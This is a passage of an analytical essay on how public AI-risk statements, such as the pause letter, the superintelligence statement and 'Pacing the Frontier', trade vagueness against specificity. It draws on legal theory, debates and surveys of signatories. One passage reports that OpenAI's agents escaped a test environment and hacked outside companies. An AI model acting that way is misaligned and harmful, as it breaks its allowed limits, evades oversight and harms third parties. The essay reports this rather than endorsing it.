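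Their main example is "sustainable development", a phrase that a United Nations commission popularised in 1987. Environmentalists could read it as a limit on growth, and development ministries could read it as permission for a better kind of growth. Ferraro and colleagues think this freedom of interpretation was key to the phrase's success, because it gave groups that were often at odds common ground for discussion. They also cite the Principles for Responsible Investment, a set of UN-supported commitments for large investors. The text gives both an investor's duty to its beneficiaries and the broader objectives of society as reasons, so a pension fund can sign for the sake of its returns and a campaign group can welcome it for its effect on the climate.

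The investment principles suggest that people who never agree can still coordinate if their different readings lead them to the same next step. An analyst who wants to protect returns and one who wants to cut emissions both need to know how much a company emits, so both will ask for the figures. The same is true of *Pacing the Frontier*, since people who want to slow AI now and people who only want the option to do so both need a way to verify what laboratories are training. The one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* is less likely to lead people to the same step. Someone who fears engineered bioweapons may want controls on DNA synthesis, which would do little for someone who fears that AI systems will escape human control.

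Ferraro and colleagues think a text needs to be paired with lasting structures in which opponents keep meeting, and with many local experiments that people can abandon if they fail. The founders of the Global Reporting Initiative, which sets a standard for companies' sustainability reports, had far-reaching aims that they deliberately didn't spell out. They put their effort into working groups of companies, unions, investors and campaigners. Gehman, Etzion and Ferraro (2022), in *Robust Action*, again recommend using the three strategies together, whereas a petition by itself provides only the text.

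Padgett and Ansell also warned that robust action "is not just a matter of behaving ambiguously". Shrewd observers look past ambiguous behaviour to the interests they suspect behind it. Cosimo was credible because his supporters really wanted contradictory things. By that reasoning, an open-ended statement would persuade few people if it came from one AI company, but might persuade many if rival companies and their critics signed it.

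### Putting off one dispute to settle others

Negotiators have a more practical argument. Suppose two governments agree to inspect each other's data centres but can't agree on what should follow a violation. They get no inspections if they insist on settling everything first. They could instead write "appropriate measures" into the agreement and begin. They would then at least learn what the inspectors can see, and by the time a violation occurs, one government may have changed its mind or left office.

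Ferraro and colleagues support this by quoting the organisation theorist James March, who observed that people who choose under ambiguity must guess their own future preferences as well as the consequences of their choice. A text that fixes the remedy today may therefore bind its signatories to preferences they won't hold for long. Ferraro and colleagues also borrow the psychologist Karl Weick's idea of "small wins". One modest success attracts allies who bring new solutions, and old opponents change their habits, so a slightly larger success becomes possible.

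Positions on AI have moved. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, criticised the 2023 pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Meyer's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). He then signed the *Statement on AI Risk*. By July 2026 he was telling reporters that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Dean Ball, who had objected to the superintelligence statement in 2025, was by then at OpenAI and signed *Pacing the Frontier*. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, Ball wrote that he didn't know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that failing to plan for one would be negligent.

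These changes don't show that the open texts had any effect. Altman told interviewers how strongly he had felt the security breach earlier that month, in which OpenAI's own agents escaped a test environment and hacked outside companies. Ball had a new employer and was considering a different text. Postponing the question did at least leave Altman with nothing to retract, because the statement he had signed neither demanded a slowdown nor ruled one out.

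The analogy with diplomacy is weakest on timing. A ceasefire usually stops the shooting while the parties argue about borders, but a petition does not stop AI development while its signatories work out what they meant. If companies keep building more capable systems in the meantime, the delay favours whoever is happy with the present course. The negotiators' argument therefore best supports an open AI statement when the statement comes with some interim step, or when little can go wrong before the next round of talks.

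### Ideas that attract a coalition

*Ideas as Coalition Magnets* (2016), by the political scientists Daniel Béland and Robert Cox, examines three vague ideas that spread beyond a single negotiation: sustainability, social inclusion and solidarity. Each helped to bring together groups with different interests. Béland and Cox argue that a coalition magnet must be ambiguous enough to attract such groups, and that it also needs policy entrepreneurs, people with the power to use the idea to build a coalition.

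"Pacing" looks like a good candidate for a demand left open. Mowshowitz considers the choice of that word over "pause", "slowdown" or "shutdown" one of the key moves in the 2026 statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI signed it and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", while Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". The two nonprofits behind the statement acted as the entrepreneurs. Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies once it was public.

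Studying three prominent ideas can show how a coalition magnet works, but not how often one fails. Tubakovic and Cino Pagliarello (2024), in *Policy change and the persuasive potential of polysemic ideas*, say that researchers have too few empirical cases, especially from varied contexts. There may be many more slogans that, unlike "sustainability", drew no coalition and that nobody has studied.

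### What the organisers said they were doing

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, that the 22-word statement was meant to unite experts who might disagree about particular risks or how to prevent them. He didn't want a "menu of 30 potential interventions", because he thought a long list would dilute the message. He also told *Fortune* that "people might object to small details", and that he hoped the statement would inspire further thought about policies. So he expected the policies to come later, after a "coming-out" by industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private.

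Simple arithmetic gives his worry about details some support. If each of 30 proposals put off 2% of the people still willing to sign, only about 55% would remain. Real objections overlap, so the loss would be smaller, but a list of individually popular proposals can still be unpopular as a whole.

More than 350 people, including three laboratory heads, had signed the short statement at publication, whereas the pause letter had few signatures from the leading laboratories. The difference isn't evidence for brevity alone, because the pause letter also asked those laboratories to stop some of their work. A one-sentence demand to stop would probably have lost the same executives. Meyer suspected that the lack of detail attracted them because it let them advertise the power of their technology without limiting what they could do next. The short statement also didn't keep everyone who had signed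 the pause letter, since Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak were not on its list when it appeared.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, defended making a specific demand. It argued that the letter and proposed pause could "help channel the political will" for wider reforms, and pointed out that UNESCO had already used the letter to press governments on its own AI ethics principles. But those principles have nothing to do with a six-month pause, so a vaguer demand might have had the same success.

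In September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly, more than 300 prominent figures backed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do, but the call doesn't specify any of them. One of its organisers, answering critics online, said that naming a specific line would probably have killed the project. The core team was unsure of the wording, and the organiser thought some drafts would have done more harm than good. A formal negotiation would have to find the right words. Hendrycks had worried that details would put people off, but this organiser argued that the drafters didn't yet know which details were correct, which is a better reason for leaving them out.

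The most direct evidence about how *Pacing the Frontier* was drafted comes from Altman, who said that OpenAI had helped shape the language, according to Axios. At least one company with a great deal at stake therefore influenced the text, which brings it closer to constructive ambiguity than the earlier statements. Mowshowitz, inferring from outside, believes that the word "stop" would have lost many signatories and that the drafters mentioned existing work on monitoring AI releases to appeal to the White House. If he is right, the wording served both the coalition and the people it hoped to persuade, but OpenAI's involvement makes Meyer's suspicion about the 2023 statement relevant again.

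### Is open wording dishonest?

An open text can deceive people only if they can't tell that it is open. A couple who agree to marry and to decide later where to live have postponed a question. If each privately assumes that the other will move, they have a hidden disagreement, and neither can prepare for it. If only one knows about the mismatch and says nothing, that person is deceiving the other.

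By this standard the *Statement on AI Risk* is fairly honest. It plainly contains no remedy, and Hendrycks explained why in a national newspaper on the day it was published. The request in *Pacing the Frontier* is also open about what it postpones, since the signatories clearly want an option but haven't said when to use it.

The phrase "emerging risks" in the same text is harder to defend. If Nate Soares is right about it, the signatories understood one another but the public didn't understand them, and Mowshowitz's approval of the ambiguity doesn't answer that charge. A better reply is that the signatories' comments appear on the same website as the text. Anyone who reads down the page of *Pacing the Frontier* will find Gao comparing the future of AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, though a senator who sees only the quoted sentence in a briefing won't see that comparison.

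The red-lines call faced a similar charge. One critic predicted confusion and conflict because signatories had imagined drastically different rules. The organiser replied that a published FAQ gave examples, such as a ban on letting AI make nuclear launch decisions, and that choosing the red lines was the next step. This is the right kind of answer, although examples in a separate document only help signatories who read it.

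### Is it empty?

The same critic thought the call amounted to asking governments to govern AI well. Few people would refuse to sign that, which suggests that a demand is empty if no well-informed person could reasonably decline to sign it. By that test, the sentence about responsible AI development that Stix and Maas rejected is empty.

The *Statement on AI Risk* excludes a position that people actually hold. Yann LeCun, who then led Meta's AI research, had not signed when Roose reported on it, and the linguist Emily Bender publicly objected that people should worry about the real harms companies do instead of "Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. A signatory can't consistently tell a legislature later that extinction from AI is a fantasy unworthy of its time. The superintelligence statement excludes more. It rules out building superintelligence as soon as anybody can,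 though it doesn't say who would enforce the ban. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories from both the political left and right, so a text can exclude an important position and still attract a broad coalition. *Pacing the Frontier* rules out the view that governments should never acquire the means to slow AI down, a view some of its opponents hold.

An open text can also show people what others believe. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. An engineer who finds more than a thousand colleagues and competitors on such a list may speak up at work. But regulators can't tell from such a statement what to do, because a text that excludes only one extreme is compatible with dozens of conflicting laws. Its signatories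 could spend years opposing each other's proposals.

### What the position predicts

If supporters of open wording are right, open statements should attract people who refused to sign specific ones, and not merely because open statements require nothing of them. The best test would be an open statement that still commits its signatories to something inconvenient, such as admitting inspectors before anyone has decided what the inspectors may order.

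Signatories should also be able to say which questions they left open, and should not feel cheated when they hear how others interpret the text. Most importantly, much of the coalition should stay together once the demand is made specific. Some people who doubted every remedy when they signed should come to support a particular one, and this should happen more often in coalitions that set up working groups or negotiations than in those that only publish a list of names. If signatories return to their old positions as soon as a legislator proposes a threshold, the open text will have shown that they share a worry without helping them agree on what to do about it.

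## The case against vague agreement

Critics of vague agreement doubt that a coalition can stay together if it leaves so much to be decided later. Some also object to Sunstein's own model, because they think even an agreement on a definite measure is fragile until people agree on the reasons for it.

### Agreement without theory

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin responded to Sunstein's idea in a 1997 lecture, *In Praise of Theory*. He thought any claim about what the law requires is a claim that some principle justifies that part of the law better than its rivals do. Lawyers usually don't have to defend the principle because nobody disputes it. But an opponent may point out that it conflicts with a principle accepted elsewhere in the law, and the lawyer must then use a more general view to argue which should give way. Dworkin called this "justificatory ascent", and he thought nobody could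 know in advance which cases would require it.

In one of his examples, people injured by a drug that several companies made can't prove whose pills they took. A court must decide whether each company should pay according to its market share. A judge could compare the companies with bystanders, who pay nothing for harm they didn't cause, or with partners in a risky business, who share its losses. Choosing between these comparisons means deciding whether liability depends on having caused the harm, which is a question of theory. For Dworkin, an analogy is only a way to state a conclusion already reached through theory.

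The same thing could happen to an AI law. Suppose a legislature requires an audit before a company releases a frontier model. Some members vote for it because they fear defective products, and others because they fear losing control of AI. A company then builds a model that it never releases and uses only to design the next one. The first group sees no customers to protect, while the second thinks this is exactly the kind of model that needs an audit. A regulator who wants to extend the rule to this model can't simply appeal to the law's purpose, because its supporters had two different purposes in mind.

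Dworkin also asks whether a result is justified, which agreement alone can't show. John Jeffries, Justice Lewis Powell's biographer, traced Powell's vote in *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 abortion case, partly to a young man Powell had known whose attempt at an illegal abortion accidentally killed a woman. If only the number of votes mattered, that memory would be as good a reason for his vote as any argument about liberty.

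Sunstein (1997) responded to the lecture in the same law journal with *From Theory to Practice*, and his earlier articles already contained much of the answer. Dworkin's ideal judge, Hercules, has the time and ability for theory that Sunstein thinks real judges lack. A judge's mistaken theory may also do more damage than a mistaken ruling, since the theory will affect many later cases. Private memories aren't the modest reasons that Sunstein expects judges to give.

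Both men accept that judges must sometimes turn to theory, so they differ mostly about how often. Sunstein's answer is convincing where someone has the authority to decide the next case. A legislature can amend the audit law once it notices the gap. The signatories of a petition have no such procedure and may never learn how the others would have decided.

### The illusion of consensus

By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and many had chosen similar ones. A European Commission expert group listed respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability, which closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt warned against celebrating this consensus in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). He called fairness an "essentially contested concept", meaning that people who fully understand the word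 still disagree about what it requires because their political and philosophical beliefs differ.

Suppose a bank receives 100 loan applications from each of two neighbourhoods. Sixty applicants from one would repay, and 40 from the other. If the bank approved exactly those people, its approval rates would differ by 20 percentage points. To make the rates equal, it would have to refuse some people who would repay or accept some who wouldn't. Some people call the first policy fair and others the second, and both groups could sign a code requiring AI to be fair.

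The signatures would give the bank no reason to prefer either policy. Mittelstadt argues that consensus on a principle doesn't justify the rules people derive from it, so each rule needs its own defence. Until someone defends a rule, developers interpret the principle as they see fit. He also thinks such declarations give policymakers a reason not to pursue new regulation.

Medicine manages with similar principles because doctors broadly share an aim, the patient's health, and because licensing boards and ethics committees turn general duties into specific ones. The profession also revised its standards after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which American government researchers left black men with syphilis untreated. AI developers had nothing comparable. Mittelstadt concedes that ambiguity can, at best, let people adapt a requirement to its context, so he mostly objects to vague words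 without institutions to interpret them. Five years after the expert group published its principles, the European Union adopted a binding AI Act whose preamble refers back to them. This partly answers his objection, because the principles didn't prevent binding law, though they may not have helped to produce it.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about artificial general intelligence. It defines an "illusion of consensus" as using shared terms in a way that gives a false impression of agreement about goals. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. According to press reports cited in the paper, an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft instead defined it by the ability to generate at least $100 billion in profits. A system that did most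 office work at a loss might meet only the charter's definition, while a narrow but very profitable product could meet only the agreement's.

Developers decide how to build a system, so they can pursue their own goals under the shared name. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this "conceptual arbitrage". Outsiders may assume the system achieves one goal when it achieves another.

A ban has the same problem. *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, hosted by Shapira, is a debate on the superintelligence statement of October 2025 between Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, and Ball, one of the statement's main critics. Ball described a future model, which he called GPT-7, that solves mathematical problems people have worked on for centuries and is better than any human at coding and legal reasoning. He expected something like it by about 2030 and didn't think it would be inherently dangerous,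 but he asked how anyone could say it was not superintelligent. Tegmark was thinking of machines that can do everything far better than people, including AI research and building robot factories that no longer need us. A ban based on Ball's reading would prohibit a useful scientific tool that Tegmark's reading might allow.

Ball had already met this problem as an official, when he helped write the White House's AI Action Plan of 2025. He explained that the plan avoided the word "superintelligence" partly because its many authors would have struggled to agree on what the word meant. News coverage introduced another reading of the statement. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described a ban until the technology "can be deployed safely", whereas the statement prohibits development. A company that built a superintelligence and kept it in the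 laboratory would violate the statement but not the ban Bloomberg described.

One reply is to define the terms better. Tegmark mentioned a paper he wrote with Dan Hendrycks and others that scores models against a definition of AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reject this approach because they think the term "AGI" now has so much cultural significance that people will project their hopes and fears onto any definition.

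However, they concede more than their title suggests. They don't think contested concepts are always a problem, and they cite the argument that disagreement over "privacy" has helped the concept adapt to new technology. In a footnote, they also allow that strong consensus may become crucial for collective action, as in the climate crisis. Organisers of AI statements believe they face this kind of problem.

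Ball repeated a comparison by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that suggests when vagueness is acceptable. Someone setting off for Chicago needs only the name of the city, but as they get closer, they need a neighbourhood, a street and eventually a house number. Similarly, "superintelligence" may have been precise enough for a philosophical discussion in 2014 but not for a law in 2025.

### Who writes the details

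Ball's main objection to the superintelligence statement is that a law enacting its prohibition would have to define superintelligence, and legislators would probably write a definition that also covered many useful systems. In practice, they might allow GPT-6 and ban GPT-7.

The condition for lifting the ban creates another difficulty. Ball argued that speculation alone can't establish whether a superintelligence is safe, so somebody would have to build at least large parts of one and test them in a controlled setting. The government would have to choose a group to do this while everyone else remained under the ban. That group would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world, and if the ban were international, the group might be a cartel of governments. In remarks that Mowshowitz reports, Ball said that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign".

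Ball added that he would have stayed silent if the statement had said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to the promise to lift the ban once there was a consensus on safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027* and signed the statement, had imagined that its drafters included this condition to win over people like Ball. If so, their attempt to moderate the text alarmed a moderate critic, because he saw that somebody would have to meet the condition.

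Ball also worried about who would influence the regulator later. General-purpose AI affects almost every industry, so its regulator would need very broad powers, and businesses or professions threatened by AI would try to use those powers. He imagined a rule that a model must not cause job losses. People who had signed because they feared extinction might then have helped create a law that protects established firms from competition.

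Tegmark replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anybody had defined "child" or "labour". Scott Alexander, a writer who also defended the statement, said that a vague declaration of values shows people how many others share them, and that specific plans can come later. He also asked why the policy Ball imagined would be worse than doing nothing. Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. The comparison is also weak because nobody could point to a superintelligence in 2025, whereas campaigners against child labour could point to a seven-year-old in a cotton mill as a clear example of what they wanted to end, even though they disagreed about borderline cases.

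In the debate with Ball, Tegmark gave a better answer when he said that a law needn't define superintelligence. It could require a company to persuade independent experts that its system wouldn't, for example, help terrorists make biological weapons or overthrow the government, just as a drug company must show that a medicine's benefits exceed its harms. He gave the example of thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that caused severe birth defects, and argued that banning drugs that deform limbs would have been a foolish response because the next drug might damage the kidneys.

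Tegmark was wrong to say that thalidomide affected more than 100,000 American babies. It harmed roughly 10,000 children worldwide. Very few of them were in the United States, because Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration refused to approve the drug without better evidence of safety. The true story helps Tegmark's argument, because Kelsey's early concern was nerve damage in adults, and a general demand for evidence protected people from a harm that nobody had yet identified.

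Ball said this was a licensing system, not a ban on superintelligence. He added that regulators usually ask for positive evidence about specific things. Aviation authorities, for instance, require a plane's turbines to meet technical standards, but they don't ask the manufacturer to prove that the plane will never crash. He doubted that anyone could write equivalent standards for a system that can do almost anything. Tegmark cited nuclear power, where he said a company can't start building until it has calculated that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years.

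The exchange partly confirms Ball's objection. Tegmark runs the organisation that published the statement, and when Ball asked how a prohibition would work, he described something like the drug approval system. Other signatories could reasonably have imagined a treaty that stops the research altogether. But discussing the details also brought the two men closer to agreement. Ball agreed that liability law can't deal with disasters that would cost more than any company could pay, and he expected governments to adopt safety standards eventually.

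Mowshowitz doesn't accept that the only choices are a global monopoly and building superintelligence as soon as it becomes possible. He points out that if they were, the second wouldn't feel nice to sign either.

### The case for a defined halt

Some campaigners have written detailed proposals. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that nobody should be allowed to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international supervision. The institute's researchers have also drafted an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, require monitoring of many smaller ones and tracking of AI chips, and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence by other routes. These limits could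 last for decades.

By common outside estimates, training GPT-4 took about 20 times as much computation as the draft allows. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Few readers of the superintelligence statement would guess that a prohibition might require this, which supports Ball's remark about signing. But a government that signed the draft would know what it had promised.

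PauseAI, an international campaign group founded in 2023, proposes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and a treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems. It identifies those systems by measures such as their size and the computation used to train them. Training could resume once there was a strong scientific consensus that developers knew how to make AI pursue the goals people intend. The proposal is far more specific about how the halt would begin than about who would decide to end it, and the superintelligence statement also leaves that question open.

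The best argument for this much detail is rivalry between countries. Neither the United States nor China is likely to hold back unless it can check that the other is doing the same. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use, but they can't check for "superintelligence" until somebody has said what to look for. A specific demand also makes evasion harder at home. A politician can agree that AI should be safe and then do nothing, but has to take a side when voting on a limit of 10^24 operations.

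Detailed demands also have drawbacks. Mowshowitz thinks the pause letter of March 2023 weakened the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* that followed. He complains that for years afterwards, opponents used the letter to mock anyone who warned about advanced AI, as though all of them had wanted that particular pause. He did not sign the letter but at first welcomed its existence, and he now thinks welcoming it was a mistake.

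A fixed numerical limit on computation also weakens over time, because better training methods let developers get the same capability from less computation. The institute's draft therefore also restricts research, but a rule against publishing certain algorithms will lose the support of some people who would have accepted a limit on giant data centres.

Vague opposition may also influence companies. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, remembers colleagues saying they had to "sell the public on AGI", or people would be angry and stop them from building it. Soares seems to see some value in open statements too, since he signed the one on superintelligence. According to Mowshowitz, he would have written it differently but wanted to avoid the narcissism of small differences.

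### Extinction and present harms

Researchers who study the present harms of AI also want specific rules, but they think talk of extinction gets in the way. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, published a reply to the pause letter within days. They argued that the harm comes from what companies do now, including exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted companies to disclose when people are looking at synthetic media and to document their models and training data. By their argument, even a precise limit on future training runs would regulate the wrong thing.

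Mitchell also co-wrote the 2025 paper on AGI, in which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that hopes and fears about AGI help interested parties claim more power and resources. They also cite a known fault that companies have been slow to fix. In 2015 image-recognition software labelled black people as gorillas, and the problem remained more than eight years later.

The claim that extinction talk displaces other concerns is partly testable. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential threats from AI didn't make participants less worried about its immediate harms. That is good evidence about public concern, but legislators have limited time and could still neglect one problem for the other. Stix and Maas would add that the two groups can often support the same measure. A requirement to document training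 data is a plausible example, but a ban on superintelligence does very little for a worker whose wages are set by an algorithm.

### Where the three positions part

Some people want to agree on measures, some want to leave the demand open, and others insist on specifics. Much of their disagreement is about facts, beginning with whether signatories understand the text in the same way. Sunstein's agreement on a speed limit works because everyone reads the number in the same way. The case for open wording requires only that signatories know what they have left unsettled. Critics suspect that many don't. To find out, somebody would have to ask signatories separately what they think the text would forbid, before they see a proposed rule.

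They also disagree about whether any specific policy would keep the signatories together. People who favour agreement on measures think some policies already would, at least modest ones such as disclosure and audits. Supporters of open wording expect some of the agreement to come later, through negotiation. Those who insist on specifics reply that a coalition that would collapse over a threshold can't deliver one, so its members might as well find out immediately. Each side can cite a different part of the debate between Ball and Tegmark, who moved closer on safety standards but not on a prohibition.

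The dispute about delay is the hardest to resolve, because it depends on how fast AI develops and on who benefits in the meantime. The Oslo Accords of the 1990s postponed the hardest questions between Israel and the Palestinians, and critics say this gave opponents of peace time to make those questions harder. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute similarly worries that AI companies can keep improving their systems while their critics debate definitions.

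Ball also dislikes vague statements, but he wants to wait before writing most of the rules because he thinks standards are better when people have practical experience with a technology. Societies learned to regulate cars this way. Tegmark agrees about cars but thinks this method fails for technologies so dangerous that a single mistake is too many, and he counts superintelligence and hydrogen bombs among them.

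## What signatories thought they were signing

Nobody appears to have asked individual signatories of any of the four AI statements what they thought the text would forbid. The available evidence is a small interview study from 2023, one signatory's public second thoughts, and the reasons for signing that other signatories chose to publish.

That evidence is easy to misread because signatories can differ both in their reasons for signing a statement and in their ideas about what it requested, and only the second difference is a problem for the statement. Suppose two legislators vote for a speed limit of 60 miles an hour, one to save fuel and the other to save lives. Sunstein has no objection to that. But if one legislator thinks the limit covers every road and the other thinks it covers only motorways, they haven't agreed on a limit.

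### The pause letter

Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two MIT students writing a course paper titled *Why They're Worried*, asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, made up of the first hundred signatories whose addresses they could find and nearly every early signatory from MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories, who came from five continents and included retired academics, law professors and chief executives.

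Almost none of them signed with much hope that the laboratories would pause for six months. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, neither expected nor hoped for a pause, and didn't believe any other signatory expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

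Many interviewees liked the idea of a pause, whether or not they expected one. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought it would be wise to "give everybody a chance to breathe a bit". Others thought a six-month pause was the wrong step even if the companies could somehow agree to it.

Most of them wanted to influence somebody. Reiner thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious when their rivals were not. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, hoped to reach regulators because he thought a thousand signatures alone would make no difference. Joe Kwon, a researcher who works on making models behave predictably in unfamiliar situations, said he would be happy if the letter drew public attention to the risks, even if the moratorium failed.

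Their fears varied just as much, and Sunstein welcomes this kind of diversity. A large majority did not share the apocalyptic worries in parts of the letter. They talked about misinformation, better phishing emails, people growing attached to chatbots, and job losses. Winfield was angry about the treatment of the Kenyan workers who moderate content for Meta, and thought it absurd to build ever larger models during a climate emergency. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, did fear extinction.

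The interviewees also disagreed about the remedy. Koppel thought that nobody could safely develop systems more powerful than GPT-4, for six months or any other period. Perilli did not want OpenAI "to stop doing what it's doing", and asked only that outsiders be able to examine a model's data and training. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, wanted to limit public access to the largest models. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wanted strong regulation of industry that left research alone.

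These people seem to have understood the letter. Its central demand was fairly clear, and Perilli understood it without hoping it would be met. Rosman explained that people who sign such a document consider whether its sentiment matches their own "on average". A judge can't vote that way, because the vote may decide the outcome. But people who expect a petition's demand to fail can endorse it for its side effects at almost no risk. So although the pause letter reads like an agreement on measures, many of the people Struckman and Kupiec interviewed had not agreed on the pause itself. They shared the view that AI was moving too fast for companies to be left to set the pace, and that governments should regulate it somehow.

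The study covers only early signatories, hundreds of whom the Future of Life Institute had approached personally, and only about a quarter of those the students emailed contributed. Most of the interviews took place a month or more after the letter came out, when no laboratory had paused, so some people may have remembered being less hopeful than they were. The interviewees also approved how the paper portrayed them. The study is a record of spring 2023, when GPT-4 was new, and is now more useful as evidence of how experts sign petitions than of what they think about AI.

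### Schneier and the word "extinction"

The *Statement on AI Risk* is very short, but one signatory, the well-known computer security writer Bruce Schneier, said he had misread it. He explained this in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* on 1 June 2023, two days after the statement's release. The *New York Times* and the BBC had both reported that experts were warning of extinction, which surprised him because he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction.

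He had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. He thought AI belonged "in the same bucket", as something to take seriously without panicking. Society could surely put as much effort into AI as into future pandemics, he thought, which he called "a really low bar". He wrote that, in hindsight, he should have focused on the word "extinction".

His reading is understandable. Most people think of a pandemic as terrible but survivable, so a reader who starts from the comparison may take "extinction" as emphasis. The headline on the Center for AI Safety's own press release, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", is also ambiguous. It could mean that AI might kill everyone and that preventing this is as urgent as preventing nuclear war, or that AI is about as dangerous as nuclear war, which would probably leave survivors.

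The difference would affect government spending. Schneier agreed with three other commentators, Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, that society should give more weight to urgent harms, such as growing inequality and the use of AI by unscrupulous companies and power-hungry governments. Someone who signed out of fear of extinction might prefer to fund research on controlling systems more capable than humans. Both could say that AI deserves priority and still compete for the same budget.

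The statement is supposed to exclude people who dismiss extinction from AI, but Schneier came close to dismissing it two days after his signature became public. He ended by saying that he should learn not to sign group statements. He is one of several hundred signatories, and his case doesn't show how many others made the same mistake, or noticed it and kept quiet.

### A ban, a pause, or neither for now

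The superintelligence statement of October 2025 had signatories who were much further apart politically. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* also lists the conservative commentator Glenn Beck and the retired admiral Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The range of names suggests that people signed for many different reasons, but a signature doesn't show what those reasons were, so what people wrote about their decision is better evidence.

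Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, gave a technical reason. He wanted new AI systems to be fundamentally incapable of harming people, according to The Decoder. Fortune (2025) noted that the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt had recently been complaining about Meta's AI products, which suggests a more immediate worry. Continuations' *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence* is by one half of a couple who fund a basic income pilot in the Hudson Valley. The couple had declined to support earlier appeals for a pause, but had come to see avoiding existential risk from superintelligence, along with reversing global warming, as a precondition for any good future. One blogger, who reposted Mowshowitz's essay on the statement, signed largely because so many prominent researchers were worried.

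In Sunstein's account, a judge could accept all of these as reasons for one ruling. But the signatories also gave different descriptions of what they had signed. In Asia Times, a scientist who had signed called the statement an "unequivocal call for a global ban" and distinguished it from the 2023 request for a temporary pause. The couple in the Hudson Valley wrote that the statement "calls for a pause".

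Part of this difference is only verbal. The prohibition has conditions for lifting it, so a supporter who expects the world to meet them in ten years can reasonably call it a pause, while one who expects the world never to meet them can call it a ban.

The scientist's reading is harder to reconcile with Mowshowitz's. The scientist wrote that the signatories wanted superintelligence research to stop. Mowshowitz, who also signed, thought the statement barred only the final steps to superintelligence. Meta had recently named its AI division Superintelligence Labs. Many of the people there would have to find other work at once if the rule covers research that aims at superintelligence, but most could carry on for years if it covers only the last dangerous steps.

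### Seventy comments on pacing

Signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* could add personal comments, which are the fullest record of what supporters of any of the four statements had in mind. A plain-text copy from 28 July 2026 preserves all 70 comments that the 1,134 signatories had left by that evening. The statement's site later listed 76 comments and 1,171 signatories, but showed only nine comments by default.

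Only about 6% of signatories commented, and they were self-selected. Nearly a quarter of signatories were anonymous, and those who gave their names were about four times as likely to comment as those who didn't. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate by Andrew Trask, based on LinkedIn's employee numbers, that about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed. The comments therefore show the range of opinion the statement could accommodate, but not how common each opinion was.

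This table sorts ten of them.

| Signatory | How AI could do harm | When | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo Gao, OpenAI | A race to build AI that creates better AI | Not stated | Coordinate to slow the race |
| John Schulman, Thinking Machines | Automated research speeds up progress | Not stated | Design ways to coordinate, with laboratories starting voluntarily |
| Laura Weidinger, Google | A race without assurances on safety or the public interest | Not stated | Introduce AI deliberately, if it is as transformative as electricity |
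| Dawn Song, Meta | Cyberattacks; self-improvement that outpaces governance | Self-improvement plausible within a few years | Build the capacity now, but use it only on rigorous evidence |
| Jeremy Hadfield, Anthropic | Pressure to cut corners on safety | Not yet dangerous; perhaps within a couple of years | Have the option to slow down |
| Micah Carroll, OpenAI | Misuse and misaligned models, with shrinking margins for error | Near future | Prepare for a possible slowdown or indefinite ban |
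| Michael Tontchev, Meta | Humans lose control of superhuman AI | 3 to 10 years | Not stated |
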